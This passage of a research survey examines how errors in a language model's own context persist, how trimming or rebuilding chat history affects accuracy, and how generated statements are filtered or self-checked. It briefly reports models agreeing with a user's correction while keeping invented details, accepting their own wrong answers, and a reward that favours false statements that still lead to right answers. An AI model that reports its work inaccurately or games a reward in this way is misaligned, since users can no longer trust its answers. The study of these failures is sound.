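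However, the test changed position along with authorship, since the model was in the middle of an answer in one case and starting a new one in the other. It also used planted errors. When Tsui took errors that models had actually made and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, got a similar result by leaving a wrong claim in the model's reasoning and repeating it under another label. Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but rejected it in 87% of trials when a copy also appeared in a block labelled as memory. Part of this effect came from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text. Chen and colleagues also counted explicit rejections, not right answers. Many models ignored the wrong claim and worked out the right answer without mentioning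 the error, so a model that didn't reject the claim didn't necessarily trust it.

Nam and colleagues found that whether wrong answers were attributed to the model or the user made little difference to accuracy. On programming problems, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 36% when the conversation contained five wrong answers under the model's name, and by 45% when a user suggested a wrong answer once. On spatial reasoning, the losses were 37% and 39%, respectively. On matters of opinion, statements under the model's name had more influence than the user's. Models changed sides in 28% of answers after an opposing view under their own name, compared with 18% after one from the user.

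The evidence for imitation is stronger. With ten copies of a randomly chosen wrong option in the conversation, 75% to 99% of the small models' wrong answers repeated that option. Chance would give about a third, since there were three wrong options. Copying an earlier answer can't explain the running sum, where each turn calls for a new number, but Cheng and colleagues found a subtler kind of imitation. They used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. They represented each solution as a tree of operations and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions that models wrote after reading a wrong draft were closer to that draft than those written without it.

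When the prompt stated that the draft was wrong, this remained true and accuracy still fell on most of the tests. Trust in the draft is a poor explanation for that, because the model had been warned. In runs where the models correctly rejected the draft themselves, the Nemotron models matched or exceeded their normal accuracy, while GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its own.

### Clearing or correcting the record

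If errors in the record cause further errors, removing them should help. Sinha and colleagues let Gemma3-12B see only its most recent turns, and the shorter this window was, the longer the model kept the running sum correct. This remedy suits a running sum because the model needs only the last total and the new word. In real conversations, a short window may drop old information that matters later.

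Asking models to check themselves worked less well. Sinha and colleagues told them to verify the previous total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. The Gemma3 models did better at first, but the checks filled their context and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply. Qwen3 models with thinking on hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

Cleaning the record can backfire when the error also exists elsewhere. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that fill in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up and saving an entry for each square. They paused the work at 319 points where an agent had saved a wrong entry, edited the record but left the wrong entry in the grid, and let GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They measured recovery as the share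 of the next two or three unfinished or wrong squares that ended up right.

| Change to the record | Recovery |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had saved the right entry | 44% |
| Note with no useful information added | 51% |
| Note added that identifies the mistake and gives the right entry | 66% |

Both the rewritten record and the truthful note showed the right entry, so a model that merely copied what it saw should have benefited from either. The rewritten record may have done harm by making the square look finished. Of the note's 15.2-percentage-point benefit, 11.6 points came from the square it named. Other models had produced these records, so the experiment tests how a model uses a record of errors but not whether it relies on its own.

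A second experiment, with everyday apps, varied whether a change had been saved and whether the report of it was true. When the change had not been saved, a false report of success cut task completion to 28%, compared with 45% after a truthful report of failure. When it had been saved, a false report of failure cut completion to 38%, compared with 49% after a truthful report of success.

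## How much of its earlier answers should a model keep in view?

In ordinary conversation, a model can often do as well with a one-sentence summary of each earlier answer as with the full text. When a user reveals a task bit by bit, the model often does better with none of its earlier answers in view. But some earlier answers contain things the user never wrote, such as a draft or the output of a software tool, and deleting those can make the task impossible.

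### Early guesses

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse models perform when a user doesn't give all the instructions at once (*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, which first appeared in May 2025). They took complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming and school arithmetic, and split them into pieces. Another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, the user asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and that two melt every 15 minutes.

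Across 15 models, scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces over several turns than when the models got all of it at the start. GPT-4.1 fell from 91.7% to 70.7% on arithmetic and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries. When all the pieces were in a single prompt, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording the instruction did little harm.

Most of the loss was in consistency. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. Good runs (the 90th percentile) scored only about 16% lower than before, but the gap between them and bad runs (the 10th percentile) more than doubled, to about 50 points.

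The paper attributes much of this to early guesses. The models often offered a full solution before they had enough information, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then built on that solution. On programming and arithmetic, the average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Part of that difference may come from how it was measured. A conversation ended as soon as an answer was right, so if the fifths were based only on the turns that took place, every conversation with a correct first attempt would fall into the last fifth.

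Newer models cope better with instructions given gradually, at least on easy problems. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on school arithmetic. It scored 99.0% when given the full problem at once, 96.0% when the user added two details late, and 80.5% when the user also changed details and switched tasks. On difficult search questions, its score fell from 65% to 46% when the user only added details late.

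In these conversations, some of the outdated information is in the user's messages, so deleting the model's answers could not remove it. Restating the user's current request at every turn raised GPT-5.5's score on database queries with task switches from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the whole request came in one message.

### Five versions of the same conversation

Huang and colleagues used real conversations, which are less tidy than instructions cut into pieces. They took 350 of them, each with 5 to 10 exchanges, from two public collections. Four models wrote new replies from the second turn onwards: Qwen3-4B, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2. Each model replied to the same message with five versions of the history:

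- the full history
- the user's messages and a one-sentence summary of each earlier answer
- the last exchange only
- the user's messages, with a placeholder for each earlier answer
- no history at all

GPT-5 compared the replies from each shortened history with those from the full one, for quality and for staying on topic. One of the researchers checked 80 of its judgements and agreed with 74 on quality. The table shows how many of the four models did comparably or better with the shortened history.

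| History | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence summaries | 3 | 4 |
| Last exchange only | 3 | 4 |
| User's messages only | 1 | 2 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

"Comparable" here even includes cases where the full history was clearly better, as long as no more than 10 percentage points separated the two confidence intervals. Still, summaries often beat the full history while using about an eighth of the text. They also made the typical reply about 25% shorter. In one conversation about training neural networks, a model given the full history mostly answered the user's previous question again. When given summaries instead, it answered the new question.

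Limits on output length may have favoured the summaries. Qwen3-4B had to stop after 1,024 tokens, including its reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B after 2,048. GPT-5's comments on both models included criticism of unfinished answers, so a history that led to shorter replies had an advantage it might not have in normal use.

Other models had written most or all of the earlier answers in this comparison, because the answers came from the original conversations. In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues gave each model its own earlier answers instead. Models then often did about as well with only the user's messages as with the full history, and DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-20B did better. One possible reason is that stronger models than these two had written the original answers, so deleting those had removed more useful material. The second experiment did not include summaries, so the evidence that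 summaries work for a model's own answers is less direct.

### What the next message depends on

Short histories often suffice because many messages don't refer to earlier answers. GPT-5 sorted the users' later messages into three groups:

- 36.4% were self-contained, such as a request to describe a film that Christopher Nolan never made.
- 30.5% gave specific feedback, such as asking for the code in Python instead of Java.
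- 33.1% referred back without specifics, such as a complaint that the second reference doesn't work.

Removing the earlier answers made little difference to Qwen3-4B's and GPT-5.2's replies in the first group but made their replies in the other two groups worse on average. Even in those two groups, replies written without the earlier answers won about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2. A model asked to switch a program from Java to Python can often write it again from the user's original request. If the user asks it to fix "the second one", it needs to see the list this refers to, though it may not need the rest of the conversation.

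### How an error carries over

Huang and colleagues also repeated the gradual arithmetic test with 103 of the problems that Laban and colleagues had split up. Removing the model's earlier answers recovered part of the lost accuracy.

In one problem, John sells planks from an 80-foot tree. He can use 80% of the tree, which he cuts into 4-foot logs. Each log makes five planks, and each plank sells for $1.20, so he gets 16 logs and 80 planks and earns $96. When Qwen3-4B had been given only the tree's height, it assumed that the tree was a cylinder 10 inches across and calculated a volume of 44.2 cubic feet. It reused that figure in later turns and got 16.3 logs, 81.5 planks and $97.80. Without its earlier answers in context, the model got $96.

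The invented width alone would have been harmless, because dividing the volume of usable wood by the volume of a log cancels it out. But the model also miscalculated the volume of the cylinder, which is about 43.6 cubic feet, and each later answer carried that error forward.

To find out how common such context pollution is, Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 examine 729 replies by GPT-5.2 in 150 real conversations. It flagged 104 replies (14.3%), spread over 59 conversations. The three largest categories were:

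- sticking to an earlier task or storyline despite a new instruction (39 replies)
- reusing unsuitable code (30)
- repeating an invented fact (27)

As described earlier, GPT-5.2 reused code when it copied a distance setting from its UMAP code into its t-SNE code. In another case, it invented the locations of some files in a charting library. The user pointed out that the code was wrong and supplied the correct commands. GPT-5.2 replied "You're right" and changed the commands, but kept the invented locations. Without its earlier answers in context, it gave the correct locations.

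The researchers checked only some of the flagged replies by hand, so 14.3% is a rough estimate.

### Would any long text have done the same?

Huang and colleagues tested whether pollution is a side effect of long contexts in general. For the 96 flagged replies in the three largest categories, they replaced every earlier answer with random text of the same length, from Wikipedia or from unrelated programs. GPT-5.2 then replied again, and Haiku flagged none of the new replies.

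This result is less informative than it looks. Haiku's instructions were to flag only errors that came from an earlier answer, and random text contains no storyline, code or invented fact that would fit the conversation, so a count near zero was almost certain. The experiment also reran only flagged replies. Haiku's average confidence in those flags was about 0.75, and GPT-5.2's replies vary between runs, so some flags would probably have disappeared even with the original history. Rerunning the same turns unchanged would have shown how many.

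The test shows that a long history alone is not enough to produce what Haiku labels as pollution. It cannot establish whether length harms replies in other ways, such as by diluting attention, because Haiku did not score their overall quality.

In *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) controlled for length by replacing a model's earlier answers with neutral acknowledgements of equal length. They then compared the model's next-token probabilities with those it gave when it received the full instruction in one prompt. The probabilities were closer to that reference with the acknowledgements than with the real answers. Because the length was the same, the difference must come from the content of the answers.

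*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* measures the effect of individual passages. The researchers took 111 passages from a model's earlier answers in 30 conversations, removed them one at a time, and reran the final turn repeatedly. They scored the results against known right answers, so no model had to judge them. On average, removing a passage raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Removing any one of sixteen passages changed accuracy by at least 25 points, up or down, but chance alone would produce about nine changes that large.

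Most of the text therefore made little difference, and a few passages mattered a lot, though chance variation makes it hard to tell which. As a check, the researchers inserted their own passages. Removing one with no content had no significant effect, while removing a false one raised accuracy by 37 points.

### A rule for when to omit answers

Since only some messages need the earlier answers, a system could decide at each turn whether to include them. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether GPT-5 would prefer the reply written with the full history. The classifier used the type of message, the length of the conversation and a numerical representation of the text. For turn $i$, the system computes

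$$S_i = \hat{P}(\text{full history gives the better reply}) - \lambda\,\frac{l_i}{\bar{l}},$$

where $l_i$ is the number of tokens in the earlier answers, $\bar{l}$ is the average of that number over all turns, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. The system keeps the earlier answers if $S_i$ reaches a chosen threshold.

With GPT-5.2, this rule kept over 99% of the performance of always using the full history, with 87% as many tokens. That saving is small compared with summaries, and a rule that keeps most of the text is unlikely to lower performance much. The classifier's predictions were weak. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases it finds, was 0.61 out of 1. None of its individual inputs had a statistically significant effect.

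A more aggressive setting saved 38% of the tokens and produced replies at least as good as those from the full history on 91.6% of turns. The rule also worked about as well for the other three models without retraining, which suggests that the need for earlier answers depends more on the conversation than on the model.

### Deleting, summarising or rebuilding

*Agentic Context Management* compares omission with a more elaborate method, called AC3, in which a second model edits the context before each reply. In the version called Reset, this works as follows:

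1. The second model reads only the user's messages and writes a complete description of the task.
2. It compares the earlier answers with that description and notes what they got right and wrong.
3. If it finds a problem, it replaces the conversation with the task description and a restatement of the work it judged correct, followed by the user's latest message.

The next table shows each method's success rate in per cent. The database column covers 107 conversations in which GPT-5.4 mini replies to a user who reveals a query bit by bit. The other columns cover 19 telephone-support tasks in which the model uses software tools to diagnose faults. Each task was run three times, and the rebuilt context came from a more cautious version of Reset.

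| Context | Database queries | Tools, GPT-5.4 | Tools, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Tools, Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 56.1 | 68.4 | 70.2 | 78.9 |
| Summaries meant to preserve content | 47.7 to 53.3 | – | – | – |
| User's messages only | 69.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rebuilt context | 75.7 | 57.9 | 57.9 | 71.9 |

Omission did well on the database queries because the user's messages contained the whole task. It never succeeded with the tools because the results of each diagnostic check were recorded only on the model's side of the conversation, so the model repeated the same checks until it ran out of steps. The rebuilt context avoided this failure, but it did no better than the full history for any of the three models.

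Summaries did no better than the full history on the database queries, although they had done well in real conversations. One explanation is that the summariser was told to preserve the content. When it was not told to look for errors, it never noted a mistake by the model in 340 summaries. A one-sentence summary leaves out most details, including most wrong ones. Real conversations may also contain fewer wrong answers than conversations where the model has to guess at half a task.

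*MT-OSC*, by Singh, Tu and colleagues, presents a method of the same name for condensing chat history in the background. This method also made little difference in the AC3 researchers' test. At its standard setting, it changed only 6 of the 107 conversations, because most were too short to trigger it. When the researchers made it act earlier, accuracy fell to 47.7%.

The second model in AC3 is also vulnerable to pollution. In small, single-run tests, letting it see the earlier answers while it wrote the task description cut accuracy from 80% to 40% on mathematics and from 53% to 11% on programming. Telling it to rely only on what the user had said was less effective than hiding the earlier answers.

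Reset also does not pick out the useful parts of earlier answers. It removed a planted false statement in 97.6% of conversations, but it kept only five of 66 ordinary passages. Its gains come from discarding nearly everything and restating the task. On mathematics, part of the gain came from the second model solving the problem itself, since 47% of its notes contained the final answer. When the notes did not reveal the answer, the gain disappeared on mathematics but remained large on programming (30 points) and database queries (26 points).

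The evidence from real conversations is less certain. GPT-5-mini rated replies based on AC3's edited contexts above those based on the full history or the user's messages alone in 72% to 92% of comparisons. But when three other models judged the same replies, they rated those based on the user's messages alone above those from Reset. Huang and colleagues also relied mainly on one model's judgments, although they checked some against a person's.

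Users can rebuild a context themselves. Laban and colleagues advise anyone whose conversation has gone wrong to gather all the requirements into one message and start a new conversation.

### Training a model to answer alike

Editing the context adds work at every turn. Lin and colleagues instead trained a model to give the same answer whether or not its early guesses are in view. They made two copies of Qwen3-8B. One copy stays fixed and sees the complete problem $c$ in a single prompt. The other sees the history $h$, which contains the same information in pieces along with the model's earlier answers. The second copy writes a final answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, and training reduces

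$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ gives the next-token probabilities of the copy in training and $\pi_0$ those of the fixed copy. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two differ, and is zero when they are identical. The fixed copy is given a cleaner version of the task but no extra information about it, so the method can't correct errors the model makes even with a clean prompt.

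About 6,000 arithmetic conversations were enough for a large improvement. The table gives accuracy on arithmetic in per cent.

| What the model saw | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Full problem | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| Problem in pieces, with the model's earlier answers | 65.9 | 82.5 |
| Full problem and a wrong solution presented as the model's own | 33.0 | 89.3 |
| Full problem and a wrong answer suggested by the user | 63.1 | 88.3 |

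The last two rows don't show whether the model gives more weight to its own statements than to the user's, because one row contains a whole solution and the other only a hint.

The benefit extended to tasks outside the training data. On programming, tool calls and database queries, the average score for instructions given in pieces rose from 48.8% to 68.0%. Across all six kinds of task, it rose from 41.7% to 55.1%. Simple prompting helped less. The untrained model's arithmetic score rose from 65.9% to 72.8% when it was asked to start afresh before answering, and to 67.0% when it was asked to wait until it had all the information.

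The gains varied between models. Arithmetic accuracy rose by only 1.7 points for Qwen3-4B and 7.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. Lin and colleagues did not train any large commercial model. A model trained this way might also ignore earlier answers that it needs. In a narrow test where an earlier answer contained useful information, the trained model scored 82.5%, the same as on the original problems. Editing a draft over several turns would be a harder test.

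### What current products do

Anthropic lets developers delete or summarize earlier context for its Claude models. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that clears the results of software tools once a conversation passes a set length. It removes the oldest results first and leaves a placeholder to show Claude that something is missing. A separate setting controls how much old reasoning stays in the context. In a guide for developers, Anthropic recommends clearing large results that an agent can fetch again, such as file contents. This should avoid the worst of the failure in the telephone-support tasks, provided the agent fetches the results again when it needs them.

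Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes replacing a long conversation with a summary, either when the developer requests it or when the context reaches a set size. One reason it gives for keeping the context small is that "response quality degrades as a conversation grows".

Anthropic introduced context editing in September 2025 and reported that it improved performance on an internal test of search tasks by 29%, or by 39% when combined with a tool for storing notes outside the context. In a separate test with 100 turns of web search, context editing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have run out of context space. Some of the benefit in long tasks may come from having space to continue rather than from removing distractions.

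These features act when a conversation gets long or a developer asks, but an early wrong guess can cause harm within two turns. Clearing tool results also leaves the model's earlier answers in place. A summary replaces those answers, but if it keeps a wrong one, the database results suggest that the error will persist.

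## How can generated statements be scored and filtered before use?

A filter scores every generated statement and discards those with low scores before the model answers. Unlike picking the most confident answer, this method judges the statement itself rather than the answer it leads to. Ideally the score would show whether a statement will turn a wrong answer into a right one, but nobody can know that without the right answer. Filters therefore score a related property: whether the statement is relevant, is true, resembles statements that helped in training, or follows from the text before it. The better filters add a few percentage points of accuracy, and they work best on short lists where useful statements are not too rare.

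### Scoring relevance

Sun, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-2 write 20 statements for each question and kept only the most relevant one. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *TSGP*, measured relevance by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how likely a statement $k$ is after the question $q$ with how likely it is on its own:

$$\text{PMI}(k; q) = \log_2 \frac{p(k \mid q)}{p(k)}.$$

A PMI of 3 means the question makes the statement eight times as likely, and a PMI of zero means the question doesn't change its likelihood. Dividing by $p(k)$ prevents bland sentences, which are likely after any question, from always ranking first. PMI might rank three sentences for the golf question as follows, with invented probabilities in parts per billion.

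| Statement | Alone | After the question | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people play golf | 10 | 40 | 2 |
| The player with the lowest score wins | 1 | 32 | 5 |
| In most games, the player with the most points wins | 0.25 | 16 | 6 |

The misleading sentence scores highest because it has the most in common with the question. PMI doesn't measure whether a statement is true or which answer it supports.

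The formula printed in *TSGP* divides by $p(q)$ instead of $p(k)$. Since $p(q)$ is the same for every statement on a list, dividing by it doesn't change the ranking. If the software follows the printed formula, it keeps the most likely statement, which in this example is the bland one.

Adding one selected statement per question raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-2 model from 32.3% to 45.5% on CommonsenseQA and from 22.8% to 30.0% on OpenBookQA. The baseline had no added statement, so these gains don't show whether PMI selects better statements than random selection would. Raters judged 82 of 100 sampled statements relevant but only 64 helpful, so at least 18 of the relevant statements were not judged helpful.

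### Scoring truth

In *Vera*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a model with about 5 billion parameters to score everyday statements for plausibility, from 0 to 1. Many of the millions of true and false sentences they needed came from multiple-choice tests. They combined each question with its right answer to make a true statement and with wrong answers to make false ones. They made more false statements by swapping the subjects of true ones. In part of the training, Vera has to pick the one true statement from a group of near-identical sentences, so it can't rely on topic or style.

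Vera computes a raw score $z$ and converts it into a plausibility:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}.$$

The constant $T$ corrects overconfidence. With $T = 1$, a raw score of 3 gives a plausibility of 0.95, and with $T = 2$ it gives 0.82. The researchers chose $T$ so that about 80% of the statements with a plausibility near 0.8 would be true. Changing $T$ never moves a statement across the 0.5 cut-off, but choosing it this way makes other cut-offs meaningful.

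They then used Vera to filter the statements in generated knowledge prompting, keeping those that scored above 0.5. The answering model was a small version of UnifiedQA. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Source of statements | No statements | All statements | Filtered by Vera |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 60.5 | 67.4 | 70.7 |
| Rainier | 60.5 | 61.8 | 64.9 |

Liu, Wang and colleagues describe the filter as making GPT-3's statements 46% more useful and Rainier's 233% more useful. Both figures correspond to a gain of about three percentage points in accuracy. The second is larger only because Rainier's statements helped so little before filtering.

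Vera was also more accurate than the model it was helping. When it answered multiple-choice and true-or-false questions by scoring the possible answers, it averaged between 82% and 86% on three groups of tests. These groups differ from the tests in the table, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a system with access to Vera might do better using Vera to answer the questions.

In a small trial on 27 reported mistakes by ChatGPT, Vera correctly flagged 20 and wrongly flagged two of the 27 corrected versions. It gave a plausibility of 0.80 to the false claim that a triangle can have a diagonal. Its makers warn that rewording or negating a sentence can distort its scores, and that encyclopedic facts are outside its scope.

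A system can check encyclopedic statements against search results. It turns each statement into a query and decides whether the retrieved passages support it, contradict it or leave it open. This works well for dates and names. But much common-sense knowledge is unwritten, and an obscure fact may have no page, so a lack of evidence is a poor reason to call a statement false. Checking also takes many searches, and when Gekhman and colleagues used it to select reasoning traces, accuracy rose by only about three points.

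Even a perfect truth check would pass idle and misleading statements as long as they were true, as all five golf sentences are.

### Scoring the effect on the answer

During training, the right answers are available, so a researcher can measure how a statement changes the probability of the right answer. A model can then learn to predict which statements will help on new questions. Research on retrieved text offers a clear version of this method. Wang, Araki and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Filter Context for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, scored each sentence of a retrieved passage in one of three ways:

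- whether it contains the right answer
- how many words it shares with the answer or, for checking claims, with the claim
- how many times likelier it makes the right answer, $p(a^* \mid t, q) / p(a^* \mid q)$, where $t$ is the sentence and $a^*$ the right answer

In the example about the word "children", the added statement raised the probability of "two" from 0.35 to 0.91, a ratio of 2.6. An irrelevant sentence has a ratio near 1, and a misleading one has a ratio below 1. For each training question, the best sentence by one of these measures became the target for a second model, FILCO, which learned to pick it out without seeing the answer. The first two measures can mislead, according to the FILCO paper. A sentence can contain the answer by accident without supporting it, and a sentence that shares many words with a false claim may reinforce the claim.

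Rainier's makers went a step further and trained the generator itself, so that it would write fewer bad statements in the first place. Let $m_k$ be the answering model's score for the right choice minus its score for the best wrong choice when it reads statement $k$, and let $m_0$ be the same margin with no statement. The reward in *Rainier* is

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(m_k) - \tanh(m_0)\big].$$

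The function $\tanh$ rises from −1 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. A statement that moves the margin from −2 to 2, turning a wrong answer into a right one, scores 0.96, and one that does the reverse scores −0.96. A statement that moves the margin from 2 to 4 scores only 0.02, because the answer was already right. The reward closely matches this report's definition of useful and harmful statements, but it also includes a small reward for partial progress toward a right answer.

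Rainier first learned to imitate GPT-3's statements and then learned from the reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier style. Imitation alone raised average accuracy by 1.9 points, and the reward added another 3.4.

The reward does not depend on truth, so a false statement can earn a full reward if it pushes the answering model towards the right choice. This happened when GPT-3 generated the statement that a tripod is a kind of easel. Language researchers judged 64% of the selected statements true, 25% false and the rest impossible to settle.

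Liu, Pasunuru and colleagues (2023) trained a single model, *Crystal*, to write the statements, answer the questions and supply the reward. The reward has the same form as Rainier's and still requires an answer key. The largest version scored 84.6% on tests like those it had trained on, compared with 82.5% for a model of the same size trained to answer directly. Without the reward stage it scored 84.1%, so the reward added only half a point. Crystal had learned to read statements as well as write them, which may have left less for the reward to improve.

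Three experts read 100 of Crystal's statements together with its answers and found that 34% supported the answer, 19% merely restated the question and the chosen answer, and 31% were on topic but supported no choice. One question was what people call frilled sharks and angler fish, which live far below the surface. Crystal generated "Deep sea animals are found in the ocean" and correctly picked "Deep sea animals", but the statement only mentions that answer and gives no reason to choose it.

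Such a statement may raise accuracy on a test, but it presents an answer as if it were evidence. Crystal's input includes the answer choices, so the statement it generates can name one of them. If that choice is wrong, the statement will support it just as firmly.

### Scoring the soundness of a step

In a reasoning trace, a sentence can be true and relevant but not follow from the sentences before it. A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution for soundness, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the finished solution. Suppose a trace says that birds have two wings, that penguins are birds, and that two penguins therefore have two wings in all. A process reward model might score these steps 0.98, 0.97 and 0.05, and the low third score shows where the reasoning failed.

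A system can score a whole trace by multiplying the step scores or taking the lowest. Multiplying penalises length, because 50 steps with a score of 0.98 each give a product of only 0.36. Taking the lowest score avoids this, but a single misjudged step can then give a good solution a low score.

The scores also depend on where the training labels come from. People can mark each step as sound or unsound, but this is slow and expensive. Alternatively, a program can have a model continue from each step many times and record how often it reaches the right answer. This measures the model's chance of success from that step rather than whether the step is sound. A faulty step gets a good label if the model usually corrects the error later, and a sound step gets a bad one if the rest of the problem is hard.

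Removing faulty steps may matter less than one would expect. Pan and colleagues' pruning cut the number of faulty steps by more than half but raised accuracy only slightly on most tests. A step can also be sound, or a statement true, without helping the model reach the answer.

Step scoring suits mathematics, where each line depends on earlier ones and a checker can redo it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found that checking finished solutions also helped most on mathematical and logical tasks. A separate background fact doesn't depend on earlier lines, so scoring it as a step adds little to checking whether it is true.

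### Why a larger pool needs a stricter filter

Suppose a filter keeps 90% of useful statements and 20% of the rest. From a list of 20 statements, 2 of them useful, it keeps on average 1.8 useful ones and 3.6 others, so a third of what it keeps is useful. From a list of 200 with 2 useful statements, it keeps on average 1.8 useful ones and 39.6 others, so only about 4% is useful. The filter's error rates are the same in both cases, but the longer list contains eleven times as many statements that it could wrongly keep.

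In general, if a list of $N$ statements contains $u$ useful ones, and the filter keeps a share $t$ of those and a share $f$ of the others, the useful share of what it keeps is

$$P = \frac{t\,u}{t\,u + f\,(N - u)}.$$

Rearranging gives the selectivity the filter needs to reach a chosen $P$:

$$\frac{t}{f} = \frac{P}{1 - P} \cdot \frac{N - u}{u}.$$

If the number of useful statements stays the same, the required ratio grows almost in proportion to the length of the list. To keep $P$ at one third with two useful statements, the ratio must rise from 4.5 for a list of 20 to 49.5 for a list of 200.

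The simplest way to increase the ratio is to raise the cut-off score, but this also discards useful statements. How many are lost depends on how much the scores of useful and useless statements overlap. Suppose both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, and their averages are far enough apart to give the 90% and 20% above. The table shows what happens when the cut-off rises just enough to keep a third of the remaining statements useful.

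| Statements, 2 of them useful | Useful share with the original cut-off | Useful statements kept with a stricter cut-off | Others kept | Chance that at least one useful statement survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 90% | 20% | 99% |
| 50 | 16% | 71% | 5.9% | 92% |
| 100 | 8% | 55% | 2.2% | 79% |
| 200 | 4% | 38% | 0.8% | 62% |

The last column assumes that a filter keeps or drops each of the two useful statements independently. On the longest list, the stricter filter drops both more than a third of the time.

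If useful statements were as common on the long list as on the short one, 20 out of 200, a third of the statements the original filter kept would still be useful. But it would keep ten times as much text, so the context would still become more crowded. Models probably run short of useful things to add as a list grows, so assuming a fixed number of useful statements is more realistic for long lists.

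Lu and colleagues measure the value of checking as $P$ minus the share of statements that were useful before checking. By that measure, the original filter adds 23 percentage points on the list of 20 and about 3 on the list of 200. It also adds little when nearly all the statements are already useful. If 18 of 20 are useful, filtering raises the useful share only from 90% to 98%.

### Can a model judge its own statements?

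A model may write a false statement because it makes a slip, such as a miscalculation, or because it relies on false information. Checking the statement can catch a slip, but if the model relies on the same false information when it checks, it will approve the statement.

In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six open models with up to about 8 billion parameters answered questions about medical images and then judged answers in a fresh context. On average, they accepted 71% of the wrong answers.

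Jin and colleagues tested whether this was only leniency by having every model judge the wrong answers of all six without being told which model had written them. They adjusted for some models being more lenient than others and for some models' errors being easier to accept. Every model was still more likely to accept its own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high as they would otherwise have been. For a model that would otherwise accept 60% of a set of wrong answers, that means accepting between 78% and 93%.

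Hiding the original answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did not help much. In 79% of cases where the first answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it. Narrower checks did better, in which the model identified a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival, then looked for that detail in a fresh context without seeing either answer. An early version of this check withdrew 24% of the wrong acceptances but also 12% of the right ones.

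A similar check for background statements would ask "Does the highest or the lowest score win in golf?" instead of "Is this statement correct?" This wording would avoid suggesting an answer, but the check could not supply a missing fact. The medical results probably exaggerate the general problem, because the same kind of model accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on everyday ones.

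Other evidence is more favourable to self-checking. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared a model's verdict on its own answer with the average probability it had given the words of that answer. The paper measures each score by the chance that it ranks a right answer above a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On school science questions, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters reached about 0.89 with the verdict and 0.56 with the probability. The verdict's advantage was weaker on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where one would expect a false belief to affect both the answer and the check. The advantage also varied between model families.

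Training can also improve self-checking. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training even small models to judge their own solutions made them much more accurate at it, and that the skill carried over to another model's solutions. These were solutions to reasoning problems, which a model can check by redoing the work. Similarly, most of the false claims that GPT-4 recognised in Zhang and colleagues' experiment were ones it could check by calculating or rereading the question.

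For remembered facts, it is a good sign if a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests this by having models answer factual questions without search tools. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. Two articles from the testing firm Artificial Analysis show large differences between leading models in late 2026. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from October, reports rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from November, reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

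Suppose a model knows 60% of the facts that a set of questions requires. With a hallucination rate of 59%, it would write 60 true background statements and about 24 false ones for every 100 facts, so 28% of its statements would be false. With a rate of 11%, only 7% would be false, and a filter would have far fewer false statements to remove.

A model with a high rate may still be able to recognise its own guesses, but answer anyway because its training favoured answering. If so, asking it to grade the statement afterwards could still help. The low rates show that some models can hold back most of their wrong answers, so it is possible for a model to separate knowledge from guesswork.

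### How independent is an independent checker?

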